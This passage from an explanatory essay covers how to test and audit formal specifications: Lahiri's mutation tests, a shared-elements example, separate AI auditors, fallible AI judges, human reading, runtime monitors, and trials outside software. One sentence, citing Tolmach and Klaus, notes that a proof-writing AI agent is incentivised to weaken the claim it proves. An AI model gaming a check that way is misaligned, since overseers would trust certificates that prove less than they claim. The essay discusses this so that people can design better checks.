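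It is also possible to test a specification before anyone has written the code. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposes a method for this. Testers start with examples of correct results, all of which the specification should accept. They then alter the results to make them wrong and measure

share of errors caught = altered results rejected / all altered results.

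One specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the answer to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3.

| Wrong answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
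| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification catches half of these errors. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and a proof checker would certify that program. The corrected specification also requires every common element to appear in the answer.

The same idea applies to whole designs. Engineers can collect designs they know are bad and check that the specification rejects each one. The tank's specification would fail this test, because it accepts a controller that lets the tank run dry. But the collection contains only mistakes somebody has already thought of. Lahiri points out that the altered results should resemble the mistakes people and AI models really make, and this is hard to arrange.

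There is some evidence of how much real danger AI-written specifications cover. When tested on hundreds of past bugs in large Java projects, they caught one in eight, including some that an older automatic method had missed. The AI models were several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Attacking and auditing the specification

The analyst can make up for some of these gaps. Engineers can give it the specification, rather than a single design, and ask for any design that satisfies it and still causes harm. If the analyst finds one, people can usually see the problem for themselves, as they can with the empty list. If it finds nothing, the result has the same weakness as any other clean report.

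It makes sense to give this job to a different AI model from the one that writes the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the claim it is proving. A separate model rewarded for finding loopholes has an incentive to expose weak claims, though it may report many loopholes that don't matter.

AI models can also judge whether a specification matches a description in words, but not reliably. In one study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Suppose that 40 of every 100 AI-written specifications are wrong, and that a judge misses 10 of those and approves all 60 good ones. Then 10 of the 70 approved specifications, or about 14%, are still wrong, which may be acceptable for a first draft but is too high for a chemical plant.

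So people have to read the specification, and its length matters. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs in about six and a half working weeks. The 6.5 million lines of proof would take more than 30 working years, but nobody has to read them. Some of the reading only has to be done once, because other certificates can reuse the description of the processor.

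But careful reading is not enough. When Lahiri and colleagues tested a set of specifications that people had already labelled by quality, they found three with the wrong label and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting. Reviewers tend to check what a specification contains, so they can miss omissions, which are often the worst errors. A sensible order would be to run the automatic tests, have the analyst look for flaws in the specification, and then have people read it along with any remaining doubts.

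### Checking that the world model still holds

Even a good specification gives no protection when the assumptions behind the proof fail. Engineers can sometimes enforce an assumption. For the picture decoder, a few lines of code could refuse any file of 64 megabytes or more, and a lock could prevent two threads from using the decoder at once. In Leip's case, a program could check the processor model before starting. These measures are slightly inconvenient, but they ensure that a condition users might forget always holds.

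When they can't enforce an assumption, engineers can use a monitor like Mitsch and Platzer's, together with a backup. This works only if

time to detect the problem + time for the backup to act < time until harm.

At Buncefield, a monitor that also measured the flow in the pipe would have had about two and a half hours to respond, while a drone near a crowd may have less than a second.

Monitoring is much better at refuting an assumption than at confirming one. Suppose the assumption is that at most one gauge reading in a million arrives too late. At one reading a minute, a plant takes 43,200 readings in 30 days. If the assumption is right, the chance of any late reading in that time is only about 4%, so a single one would be a good reason to stop and investigate. But a month with no late readings proves very little. To support the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence, the plant would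 need about 3 million readings with none late, which would take nearly six years.

A monitor also can't check for something that nobody has thought to measure. Leip's condition that nothing outside interferes with the program covers every possible kind of interference, but engineers can watch only for the kinds they know about. An analyst with access to incident reports could suggest more, and each suggestion could lead to a new sensor or a more cautious world model.

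### What would count as evidence outside software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where the world model describes a chip and an operating system that engineers designed. Keles compares the parts of a program to those of a car. It is fairly clear what it means for an engine to work correctly, but there is no formula for a good seat, and correctness is similarly harder to define for software that is closer to people. Dickson raises related doubts about physics and biology.

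Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with past accidents. They could collect 100 accidents at chemical plants, along with the documents that engineers had before each one. A team that did not know what had happened would write the specification and world model for each plant. A second team would then sort the accidents:

| What happened in the accident | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The controller broke the specification while every assumption held | A proof would have exposed the flaw beforehand |
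| An assumption failed | Only monitoring or a better world model could have helped |
| The plant met the specification and still caused harm | The specification left out the danger |

If most of the accidents fell in the top row, certificates would be very valuable for such plants, even at high cost. If few did, as Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation suggests, more effort should go into hazard analysis and monitoring than into proofs. Any AI model in the first team may have been trained on reports of famous accidents, so the researchers would need incidents that companies had never made public.

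A trial with real machines would be slower but more convincing. A manufacturer could publish the certificate for a delivery drone or an infusion pump, then let attackers try to make it cause harm by any means, including heat, radio interference and tampering with the sensors. HACMS showed that verified software can resist skilled attackers who already have access to part of the system. If a certified machine also withstood attacks on its sensors and surroundings, that would support using certificates for much more than software.

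Success with drones and pumps would not show that a certificate can cover the danger from machines such as DNA synthesisers, where the harm depends on living cells and on what customers intend. To test a specification for these machines, biosafety experts could keep a secret collection of dangerous orders, including disguised ones, and mix them with ordinary requests from laboratories. A specification that rejected all the dangerous orders but also half the ordinary ones would be of little use to biologists. If a specification rejected the dangerous orders and very little else, and kept doing so as the experts added new disguises, that would be the best evidence yet that people can specify a biological danger precisely enough for a certificate to cover it.
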